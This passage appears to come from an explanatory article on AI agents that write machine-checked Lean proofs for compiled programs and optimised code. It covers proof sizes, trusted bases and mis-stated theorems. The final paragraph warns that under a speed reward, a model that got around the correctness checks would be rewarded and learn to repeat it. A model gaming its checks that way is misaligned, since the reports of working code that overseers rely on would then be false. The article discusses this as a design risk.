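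The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is more than 4,000 times the length of CompCert's. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. No person could read all of that, but no one has to, because Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

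These proofs would not work as a correctness gate for a speed reward, because a library that did nothing would also never crash. But unlike the Lean rewrites, they cover compiled code, so users don't have to trust a compiler or a translation. They still rely on a model of a single-threaded RISC-V computer running Linux, and OpenNET notes that they don't cover problems with threads or faulty hardware.

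Google DeepMind's system proves more demanding properties of compiled code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the reference implementation of Signal, an encrypted messaging protocol. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which define the properties and the processor's behavior.

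Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to stating the right theorem. In their example, a program that translates mathematics into Lean was given the false claim "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The program declared x to be a whole number, and because no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable. Optimization largely avoids this problem because the reference program already specifies the right result for every input, and the evaluator, not the agent, states the theorem.

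Ye and colleagues tested an existing agent and did not train it on the speed of its proved rewrites. They suggest training on records of successful and failed attempts, which could teach a model when to keep working on a proof and when to change the program. Training with a speed reward would make any flaw in the four checks more serious, since a model that got around them would be rewarded and learn to do it again. If the reward equaled the raw speedup, the table for increasing subsequences would earn 4,468 and a typical rewrite about 1.1, so a few slow reference programs would dominate the training. A logarithmic reward, like the one in the MLIR environment, would reduce that imbalance.
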